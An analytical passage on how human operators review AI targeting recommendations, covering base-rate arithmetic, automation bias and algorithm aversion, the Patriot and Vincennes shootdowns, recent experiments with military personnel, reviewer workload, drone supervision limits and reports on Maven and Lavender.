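The captain then has to change the conditions for firing. A practical rule would require a radio check with the carrier before firing on an unknown contact near the jets' return route, if the contact is far enough away to allow it. The captain would have to set that distance in advance and practise the check with the carrier's crew. A rule against firing without working IFF would be too strict, because a cruise missile flying as fast as the jet in the earlier example covers 30 kilometres in two minutes.

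## Accepting or rejecting a model's recommendation

Even when the records are current and the network is working, an operator has to decide whether to accept the model's recommendation. At Minab, according to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. How much trust a recommendation deserves depends partly on the model's accuracy and partly on how rare real targets are. Rarity is easy to overlook and can matter more than accuracy.

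### Why an accurate model can be mostly wrong

Suppose a model examines 10,000 objects, 200 of which are real targets. It flags 90% of the targets and only 5% of the other objects. That produces 180 correct nominations and, because there are 9,800 other objects, 490 false alarms. The operator therefore receives 670 nominations, and only 27% of them are correct.

The general formula is:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{p \times s}{p \times s + (1 - p) \times f}$$

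Here *p* is the proportion of objects that are real targets (0.02), *s* is the proportion of real targets that the model flags (0.90), and *f* is the proportion of other objects that it wrongly flags (0.05).

Suppose the developers test the same model on a set of images in which half show targets. Then *p* is 0.5, and 95% of the flags are correct. A commander who has seen only the test result will expect about one flag in 20 to be wrong, but in the field nearly three in four are wrong.

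An operator who reviews the nominations acts as a second filter. If the operator passes a proportion *a* of the real targets and a proportion *b* of the false alarms, the formula becomes:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{p \times s \times a}{p \times s \times a + (1 - p) \times f \times b}$$

The table applies it to three imaginary reviewers.

| Who decides | Real targets passed | False alarms passed | Share correct | Real targets missed, out of 200 |
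|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 |
| Careful reviewer (passes 95% of real targets, 10% of false alarms) | 171 | 49 | 78% | 29 |
| Deferential reviewer (passes 95% and 60%) | 171 | 294 | 37% | 29 |
| Distrustful reviewer (passes 60% and 6%) | 108 | 29 | 79% | 92 |

The deferential reviewer looks at every nomination and still leaves a list that is mostly wrong. The distrustful reviewer's list has as high a share of correct nominations as the careful reviewer's, but it leaves out almost half of the real targets. An inspector who checked only that share would rate the distrustful and careful reviewers equally.

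The share correct depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which depends on what the reviewer can see. The 490 false alarms are the objects that most resembled targets to the model, and many will also look like targets to a person studying the same image. A reviewer with a second source, such as radio intercepts or a map of schools, has a better chance of catching them. Because these objects resemble targets, an operator's score on ordinary practice images may be a poor guide to how many of the model's mistakes that operator would catch.

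### Trusting a model too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as the deferential reviewer does. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. An operator who looks only at nominations will make this error with the 20 targets the model missed.

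Algorithm aversion means rejecting an automated output that deserved more trust. It gets less attention in debates about military AI, perhaps because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Yet in some tasks, human intervention makes things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

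### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Real targets were much rarer for Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq than in the imaginary example. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In Iraq it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that over 30 days Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

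Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots also shot down two of those aircraft, one American and one British, killing three airmen. That is about one mistake in 20,000 sorties, a false alarm rate far below the 5% in the example. But two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same proportion and calls it unacceptable. The Defense Science Board points out that the roughly 60 Patriot units watching the sky had possibly millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

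A careful reviewer might have stopped these engagements, but the Army had not set up the operator's job for careful review. According to the Defense Science Board, the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and the Army trained operators to trust the software. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

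Operators also had little information to check the software against. Mode IV, the IFF system of the time, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and data links to other air defence units were weak. The board describes a Patriot battery on the battlefield as "very much alone".

The Patriot shootdowns are a standard example of automation bias, although the term makes the fault sound more individual than it was. Kahn and colleagues note that the organisation is responsible for the error when its procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which seems to fit the Patriot case well.

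The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, and creating safe return corridors for aircraft. It also accepted that a heavy missile attack would require the automatic design, because crews would have no time to review each track. The Army's mistake was to use settings meant for such an attack when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. A psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017), observes that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

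### The *Vincennes*, 1988

The opposite error is to reject a correct output. Writers often cite the US cruiser *Vincennes* as an example, which the official record supports only in part. On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

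The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts the first half of that account. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system gave the crew accurate sensor data, which they misread, but no identification of the aircraft type that they could have rejected.

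The misreading began when the operator responsible for identification picked up a military IFF reply that the crew's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that reply, which may have come from another aircraft. The operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. One officer suggested that the contact might be commercial, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

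Another operator then reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, as an attacker might. It was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired, higher than his earlier estimate of 11,000. Three colleagues also believed it was descending, although investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between his first report and the captain's decision to fire.

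Crowe argued that these errors probably did not change the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain had less than five minutes to decide about an aircraft flying towards him and not answering warnings. Crowe is probably right about the captain's options. But if correct data would have led to the same decision, the problem was that the aircraft was assumed hostile until proven otherwise, which a more accurate sensor would not have fixed.

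The crew expected an attack and believed they saw one, so they overrode good data even though they did not distrust the machine. This differs from algorithm aversion and needs a different remedy. Crowe recommended that the large display show whether a contact was climbing or descending, so that nobody would have to work it out from changing numbers. The Pentagon planned display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

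### Cadets and the public

The Patriot and *Vincennes* shootdowns involved older automation, and each shows only how people acted on one occasion. Three recent experiments show more broadly how military personnel respond to AI, though in much calmer conditions.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers measured errors using only the five easier pictures, in which people could check the advice against what they saw.

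The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both figures include trials in which the advice was right, where this error was impossible. In trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%) do not overlap.

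So the gap is probably real, but its cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that West Point's training helps, and the cadets knew much more about AI than the public. Yet in the statistical model, a person's background in AI did not predict errors. The cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, and the gap remains. The gap may reflect motivation, or the kind of person who gets into West Point. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

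The study by Kahn and colleagues provides useful evidence on automation bias but very little on aversion. The researchers classify 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as algorithm aversion, and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. For the cadets, that is 229 of 516 trials, but the design implies that the advice was correct in only about 258, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. People who identify most aircraft correctly by themselves would already agree with most correct advice and have no answer to change, and the measure appears to count this agreement as rejection. The researchers acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

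### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, offers stronger evidence on aversion. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. The study's project page outlines the design. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, describes a survey in which participants make simulated decisions using intelligence from either an AI or human analysts.

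Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information, and they found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky does not give the size of the gap and cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

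Approval rates were also higher among men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary, according to a reader's comment that cites the paper's tables. The comment appears under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the paper's abstract.

The finding shows only how people treat the AI's recommendations relative to those of human analysts. For example, a person who approves 90% of the strikes that analysts propose and 80% of those the AI proposes prefers the analysts' proposals, but may be approving far too many of both. The preference may also be good judgement, if the analysts are more reliable. Calling it aversion in the strict sense would require knowing that the AI deserved as much trust as the analysts.

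Shereshevsky is right, though, that legal scholars often assume automation bias in military settings without evidence. In this experiment, military personnel looking at a realistic targeting screen did not simply defer to the machine.

### Australian trainee officers and AI labels

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested a faster decision. Trainee officers played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. In each 20-second video, a person appeared holding a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and the participant had to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had labels like those an AI vision system would produce, some correct and some wrong, and others had none. The labels made no difference in the first round, which had 54 participants, so the researchers blurred and darkened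 the videos and repeated the test with 27 new participants.

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. With clear video, participants decided correctly 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with no label and 75.9% with a wrong one. With poor video, they did best with a wrong label, at 72.2%, probably by chance.

This is only weak evidence that labels do not matter, because the samples were small. In one set of blurred videos, the model's estimate of correct decisions was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. The difference was not statistically significant, but an effect of that size would matter in combat, and 27 people are too few to rule it out.

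The object in the person's hand made a much bigger difference. In one set of clear videos, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when the same person held an oddly shaped camera. The correct decision with the camera was to hold fire, so participants shot the person about two-thirds of the time. The researchers infer that participants hesitated to shoot from reported rates of 96.1% for withholding fire and 68.9% for shooting. However, these figures make more sense as the share of each kind of decision that was correct, which would mean that nearly all decisions to hold fire were right and almost a third of decisions to shoot were wrong.

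A good label did not help most with the camera, though it should have. One reason may be that participants had stopped believing the labels. Many said they no longer trusted the AI once they noticed a mistake. They also remained very confident in their own decisions, including the wrong ones.

### Why the findings differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The West Point study measured whether people changed an answer, the Israeli study whether they approved a strike, and the Australian study whether they shot the right person. The same participant could show automation bias on the first measure and aversion on the second without any change of attitude.

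The advice in two of the experiments was also unusually bad. About half of it was wrong at West Point, as were half of the labels in the Australian experiment, so ignoring it was reasonable. Real systems should be more accurate, which may make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. These two experiments therefore probably understate automation bias among operators of a system that has worked well for months.

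High stakes can make people either more or less willing to accept a model's recommendation. In the Israeli experiment, participants could see that approving a strike would harm civilians, and they became more wary of the AI as that harm increased. The captain of the *Vincennes* faced a different risk, that his own crew might die if he wrongly held fire. High stakes probably make people favour whichever mistake they fear less, which only sometimes means rejecting the recommendation. An experiment in which the participant's own side faces no danger cannot test this.

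The form of the advice may matter too. Participants at West Point read one sentence from an adviser and could check it against a picture, whereas people who use chatbots get fluent, agreeable answers and often have nothing to compare them with. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, a US business school, in which users of language models relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". This evidence is civilian, but military staff are starting to use the same kind of model.

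Combat adds pressures that none of the experiments reproduced. Many of the Australian participants felt no urgency, and respondents took a median of 12 minutes to complete the West Point survey. By contrast, press reports said Israeli officers approved some target nominations in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts were probably wrong.

### What explanations, confidence scores and training change

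In the Israeli experiments, people were more willing to accept a recommendation when they had more detailed information about it. Whether that is an improvement depends on which recommendations they accept. The distrustful reviewer in the table passes 60% of the real targets and 6% of the false alarms. If a persuasive explanation reduced this reviewer's aversion and raised those rates to 90% and 18%, the reviewer would pass 54 more real targets but also 59 more false alarms, putting more innocent people at risk. The share of passed nominations that are correct would fall from 79% to 65%.

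An explanation is most useful when it helps the operator find out that the model is wrong. If a display highlights the part of a truck that looks like a launcher, the operator learns why the model chose its label and may be more inclined to agree. The date of the image and a report from another sensor would let the operator test the label. Kahn and colleagues cite research consistent with this. The designs that work best against automation bias prompt people to verify outputs independently, whereas explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

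The usefulness of a confidence score depends on its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Outputs with a calibrated score of 80% are right 80% of the time. Calibration depends on how common targets are. The model in the first example was right in 95% of its flags on a test set but only 27% in the field, so scores that developers set using the test images would badly mislead an operator. Someone has to check the scores against results from the area where the force is using the model, and check them again when the mix of objects changes.

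In the West Point experiment, researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases after hearing from an extensively tested adviser and in 4.6% after hearing from one still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. Cadets did not respond significantly differently to AI and human advisers. Neither this experiment nor the Australian one tested numerical scores.

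Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' reaction was sensible, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random. The cadets trusted a description they could not check. Operators are in the same position when a supplier tells them how well a system performed in trials.

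Training can reduce automation bias or create it. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the software, and they did. The West Point result is encouraging, but the study cannot separate the effects of training and selection. In *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (Defense One, 2026), Horowitz said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The study also found no difference in aversion between cadets and the public, though its measure may have been too crude to detect one.

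The Australian results suggest teaching something more specific, namely roughly how often a system is wrong and with which objects, because one visible mistake may be enough to make people ignore it. Trainees could practise on a realistic mix in which most objects are harmless and the model is usually right, so that they learn to expect false alarms and to keep checking after a long run of good advice. None of the three experiments tried this.

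None of the studies followed operators using a real system over weeks of duty, when people are tired and a commander is waiting for an answer. Forces could collect some of this evidence themselves, but their ordinary records would be skewed, because an investigation may discover that a strike hit the wrong object, while usually nobody checks whether an operator wrongly rejected a real target. A force that studies only its strikes can learn something about automation bias, but to find out how many good recommendations its operators refused, it must also check a sample of those they rejected.

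## How many decisions an operator can check

The careful reviewer in the earlier example stopped nine in ten false alarms, but checking that carefully takes time. Whether a force has given its reviewers enough time depends partly on how long each check takes and how long a shift lasts.

### Minutes per nomination

Suppose four reviewers work a 12-hour shift and are busy checking nominations for 70% of it. The rest goes on breaks, handovers and phone calls. Together they have 4 × 720 × 0.7 = 2,016 minutes. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can clear 134 nominations:

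$$\text{nominations cleared} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{shift length} \times \text{share of time spent checking}}{\text{time per check}}$$

If 300 nominations arrive in a shift, the reviewers can spend just under seven minutes on each, or check 134 properly and leave 166 for the next shift. If nominations keep arriving at that rate, the backlog grows by another 166 every shift. Checking all 300 properly would take nine reviewers.

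This team would need five shifts to check the 670 nominations from the earlier example. To finish in one shift, the reviewers would have to check each nomination in three minutes.

The effect of shortening a check to seven minutes depends on what the reviewer leaves out. Reading the same evidence faster may make the check only slightly worse, but skipping the request for a newer image could make it much worse, as it probably did at Minab. A force can measure the effect only by testing its own reviewers at different speeds.

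Planning for 70% rather than 100% makes sense partly because people work badly when they are always busy. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) models an operator whose reactions slow down both when there is almost nothing to do and when there is no let-up. Its system suggests a rest whenever the operator's workload passes a threshold. Nominations also arrive unevenly. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and one reviewer whose checks average 15 minutes, a nomination waits an average of 35 minutes if the reviewer is busy 70% of the time and 135 minutes at 90%. A truck with a missile launcher may not stay under its trees that long, so a long queue puts pressure on the reviewer to hurry.

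A commander with too many nominations can add reviewers or raise the score an object must reach before the model flags it, though raising the score means missing more real targets. Sorting the nominations first is of limited help, because a two-minute look at each of the 300 uses 600 minutes and leaves time for only 94 full checks. If 27% of the nominations are correct, as in the earlier example, about 219 are false alarms. Reviewers would have to discard 206 of those without losing any real targets, which would be hard to do in two minutes each.

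### One operator, several drones

Similar arithmetic limits how many drones or ground robots one person can supervise. Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. It depends on how long a vehicle can be left alone (neglect time) and how long the operator needs to attend to it (interaction time):

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

For example, a drone might fly alone for ten minutes and then need two minutes of attention. While it flies, the operator can attend to five others for two minutes each, so one operator can handle six drones. This works only if the operator takes no breaks and each drone needs attention exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one.

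Real vehicles don't take turns like this. They wait while the operator deals with another vehicle, or because the operator hasn't noticed that they need help. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes the operator as the bottleneck and tries to shorten the queue by having each robot decide whether its problem is worth an interruption. A later version of the fan-out formula adds the waiting time:

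$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

With an average wait of three minutes, the limit in the example falls from six drones to three. The correction is rough because the wait depends on the number of drones. Planners therefore need to measure the wait in a trial with about as many drones as they intend to use.

Measured limits vary with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises an early study by Olsen and Wood that found diminishing returns after about eight simulated robots in a search task. In the search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), the fan-out, or number of robots one person can handle at once, was only 2.30 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for those that could not. Each robot therefore took up 43% of the person's time if it could plan and 60% if it could not.

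In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised a fleet of inspection drones through a mixed-reality display. In preliminary studies, replanning a drone's route took about 51 seconds, taking manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS took 38, and relaunching a recharged drone took 5. Each drone needed one of these interventions about every 263 seconds, and half of the interventions were relaunches. These figures imply a limit of roughly 9 to 12 drones.

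Averages like these don't show how busy an operator is at the worst moments. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of a single robot that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that this estimate doesn't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long they could wait. In war, alerts would often arrive together, because an enemy who jams GPS affects every drone in the area. If ten drones lose GPS together and each needs 38 seconds of the operator's attention, the last one waits nearly six minutes.

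The formula also assumes that the operator works equally well with any number of vehicles. *From One to Many* (2024) found that operators' mental load was higher when more robots were active.

None of these tasks involved deciding what to attack. Adding that decision changes how many drones one person can supervise more than any improvement in the display does. If each drone proposes one target an hour and each proposal takes 15 minutes to check, one person can supervise at most four drones, even if the drones fly themselves perfectly. A claim that one soldier can control 50 drones may be true of flying them without covering the work of checking their targets.

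### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure for how much labour AI saves in targeting comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's first test, in August 2020, had not gone especially well. By early 2026, every US combatant command had Maven licences.

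The US military then used the system on a much larger scale in the war in Iran, where the first day's 1,000 targets grew to more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region "from weeks to hours". These figures must describe different processes. Some steps, such as matching a target to an available aircraft, may well take seconds now, but neither figure measures how long a person spends deciding whether a building is a barracks.

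The staffing figure also leaves out people's mistakes, and it doesn't separate the 2003 staff who checked targets from those who moved data between systems. If most of them moved data, which fits Cukor's account of how analysts used to spend their time, the corps could lose them with little harm to target review. If several hundred checked targets, either the remaining 20 work very differently or much of the checking is no longer done.

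The pace of the Iran strikes also doesn't prove that reviewers were overwhelmed. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 checks take 250 hours. On the assumptions of the first example, about 30 reviewers split evenly between two shifts could do them in a day, and Central Command could surely find 30 people. But if a proper check means ordering and studying a new satellite image, each one may take closer to four hours, and the same list would need more than 470 reviewers. The public figures don't include the time per check, so the number of strikes is very weak evidence of the quality of review. A force can also do much of this work for fixed sites before the war begins.

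### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

Lavender is an Israeli military database that uses AI to link Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, which shared their testimony with *The Guardian*, that the database listed as many as 37,000 men at one point in the Gaza war.

One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, the four reviewers in the first example could get through the entire list in just over six shifts, compared with 276 shifts at 15 minutes a name.

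The volume of nominations alone doesn't explain why the officer spent only 20 seconds on each. By the officer's own figures, 50 approvals at that pace take about 17 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, the officer could have spent several minutes on each name. The same applies to the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other targets. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said it had produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 per year previously. Three reviewers could give each of those 100 targets 15 minutes in a single shift, though proper checks may take far longer than that.

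In the other account, the decisive choice was made earlier, by the commanders who decided how much error to accept. According to the officers, the military approved Lavender for sweeping use after a sample check found it 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong on it. An officer who defended the system said that in wartime nobody has time to examine every junior militant carefully, so "you're willing to take the margin of error". In this account, the check was short because of a policy, and a reviewer who wanted to spend longer would have been working against that policy.

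The Israeli military rejects much of this. It says it has no AI system that identifies terrorists, that the database only cross-references intelligence sources, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports.

The second account seems stronger because it explains why the check could be so short when the volume did not require it. But it relies on the same anonymous testimony, and the time reviewers spent still matters, since reviewers who caught nine errors in ten would have cut 3,700 wrong names to 370. The military's directives don't settle the question either, because a rule that analysts must examine each target independently has little effect if they spend 20 seconds on each one. Records of how long they actually spent would be better evidence than either side's statements.

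### When approval is not control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the US House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none represented the Pentagon. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, shows that the *+972* article on Lavender went into the record.

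In a joint statement from June, more than 200 groups and advocates called for a halt to the use of AI in choosing and striking targets. They argued that having a human in the loop risks becoming a way of "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) also question whether human control is real. They point out that the United States and Israel both give a person formal authority to veto each target, but argue that the arrangements around that person, such as incentives and time pressure, make real control unlikely.

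The witnesses' warning that approval "may not be enough" is sound, but it doesn't specify when approval does amount to control. One condition that can be verified is whether a team has enough time to check each nomination properly. If it has time for 134 proper checks but approves 300 nominations, at least 166 are approved without a proper check, however conscientious the team is.

The refusal rate can also help an inspector judge whether reviewers are catching a model's errors, but only if the inspector knows how accurate the model is in the field. If 73% of its nominations are wrong, reviewers who refuse only 5% are letting nearly all the errors through. A low refusal rate is less concerning if the model is right 99% of the time. Just Security says that opaque systems can make it hard for operators to tell when outputs are unreliable, particularly at greater speed and scale. Giving reviewers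 more time does not help if they have nothing to check the output against.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. A force could also fix the shortage of review time by limiting nominations to the number its reviewers can check, so the shortage alone does not justify a moratorium. The case for one also needs other grounds, such as doubt that any force at war would keep to that limit. That doubt is reasonable, given that the lists went out unvetted at the start of the Iran war.

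### Whether speed leaves more time for judgement

Supporters of these systems argue nearly the opposite, that software takes over the tedious work so people can concentrate on the difficult decisions. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* notes that proponents expect AI to reduce cognitive burden and improve situational awareness. Judgment suffers when analysts spend 16-hour days watching drone video or have to switch between eight disconnected screens, as Stanley recalls some doing.

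Some of the gains from AI are hard to dispute. The head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, cited by the Washington Institute, says AI gets threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A crew that learns of a missile battery that much sooner has more time to decide how to respond.

For target review, the argument depends on what the force does with the time it saves. Suppose the 15-minute check consists of ten minutes gathering information and five judging it, and software cuts the gathering to one minute. The force can then use the nine minutes saved in several ways.

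| Use of the saved time | Reviewers | Nominations checked per shift | Minutes of judgement on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 4 | 134 | 5 |
| Longer judgement | 4 | 134 | 14 |
| More nominations | 4 | 336 | 5 |
| Fewer reviewers | 2 | 168 | 5 |

Reviewers deliver what the supporters promise only if they spend longer judging each nomination. Checking more nominations instead isn't necessarily careless, since each still gets five minutes. But if reviewers miss the same share of errors as before, checking two and a half times as many nominations will lead to two and a half times as many wrong approvals.

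Available evidence about Maven suggests that the US military has mostly chosen to process more targets with smaller teams. The Army corps advertised a staff one-hundredth the size, and the Pentagon advertises the number of targets struck. Steven Feldstein, the Carnegie Endowment's witness at the September hearing, told *Newsweek* that forces are using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also reports his view that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. This evidence concerns priorities, and some reviewers may still have gained time.

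Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and wants them to redesign it so that AI strengthens review as well as speeding up targeting. In a British practice Summers describes, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen at all. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people. Any time the software saves is probably best spent on these policy questions, because there is no fixed rule that a model could apply to them.

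Software could also reduce the reviewers' load. In the example with 300 nominations and 219 false alarms, a second system that removed three-quarters of the false alarms would leave 136 nominations, almost exactly the number four people can check properly. That system would have to use different evidence, or it would probably repeat many of the first model's mistakes.

Counts of civilian harm are an obvious way to test whether faster systems improve judgement. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied the early use of Maven in US strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is evidence against the claim that the technology has already made strikes more careful, but it can't show that Maven caused the rise, because more strikes, looser rules or a different kind of target could have had the same effect. A useful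 comparison would need the harm per strike, for similar targets under similar rules, and the time reviewers spent on each strike.

Forces could get a clearer answer by running an experiment in which trained reviewers check realistic nominations, some deliberately wrong. They would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the software. Half of each group would receive 134 nominations per shift and the other half 300. Logs would record how long each reviewer spent gathering information and judging it, which errors they caught and which real targets they rejected. If reviewers with the software catch more errors than those without it at 134 nominations but not at 300, the software can improve review, as its supporters argue, but forces lose that benefit when they set the workload too high, as critics argue.

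## Operators from different countries working together

The 15-minute estimate for a proper check assumed that the reviewer understood the nomination. A nomination from another country's model is harder to understand because the reviewer may not know what the model's labels mean, how often it is right or whom to ask about it. Compatible data links and file formats deliver the nomination to the right screen but don't provide this information.

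### When two national models disagree

In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, the British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described to a conference in Denver a case in which two member states send a NATO commander contradictory intelligence reports. Each state has an AI model trained on its own imagery, labelled according to its own conventions. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, on what basis and with what confidence, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*.

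Suppose model A labels a vehicle hostile with 80% confidence, and model B labels it not hostile, also with 80% confidence. Before seeing either report, the operator thought the two possibilities equally likely. If the operator takes both scores at face value, the reports cancel out and the chance that the vehicle is hostile stays at 50%.

The models' accuracy records give a different answer. Model A is well calibrated, so it is right 80% of the time when it gives a score of 80%. Model B is right only 60% of the time when it gives that score. If the models make their mistakes independently, the operator can combine the reports by multiplying odds:

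$$\text{odds that the vehicle is hostile} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{8}{3}$$

The first fraction is the starting odds, the second is the weight of A's report and the third is the weight of B's. Odds of 8 to 3 mean a 73% chance that the vehicle is hostile. That is far too uncertain for a strike, since more than one in four such vehicles would not be hostile, but it is a good reason to ask for another image. An operator who believed the two reports had cancelled each other out might move on instead.

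The 73% assumes even starting odds. Suppose testers measured both records on an even mix of hostile and other vehicles, but only one vehicle in ten in the area is hostile. The starting odds are then 1 to 9, and the same two reports give a 23% chance that this vehicle is hostile.

It also depends on the models making different mistakes. Independent models with these records would both be right in 48% of cases. Two models trained on similar images might both be right in 55% of cases, and both be wrong more often as well. A would then be right in 83% of disagreements rather than 73%, and the two models would be right in 79% of agreements rather than 86%. So an operator who sees two allies' models agree should ask whether the models were trained on similar images.

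Sometimes reports that seem to conflict are both correct. One country may use "hostile" for anything that belongs to the enemy, and another only for something that poses a threat. The first could then correctly report an enemy fuel truck driving away from the front as hostile, while the second correctly reports it as not hostile. An operator who doesn't know the definitions can't discover this by calculation.

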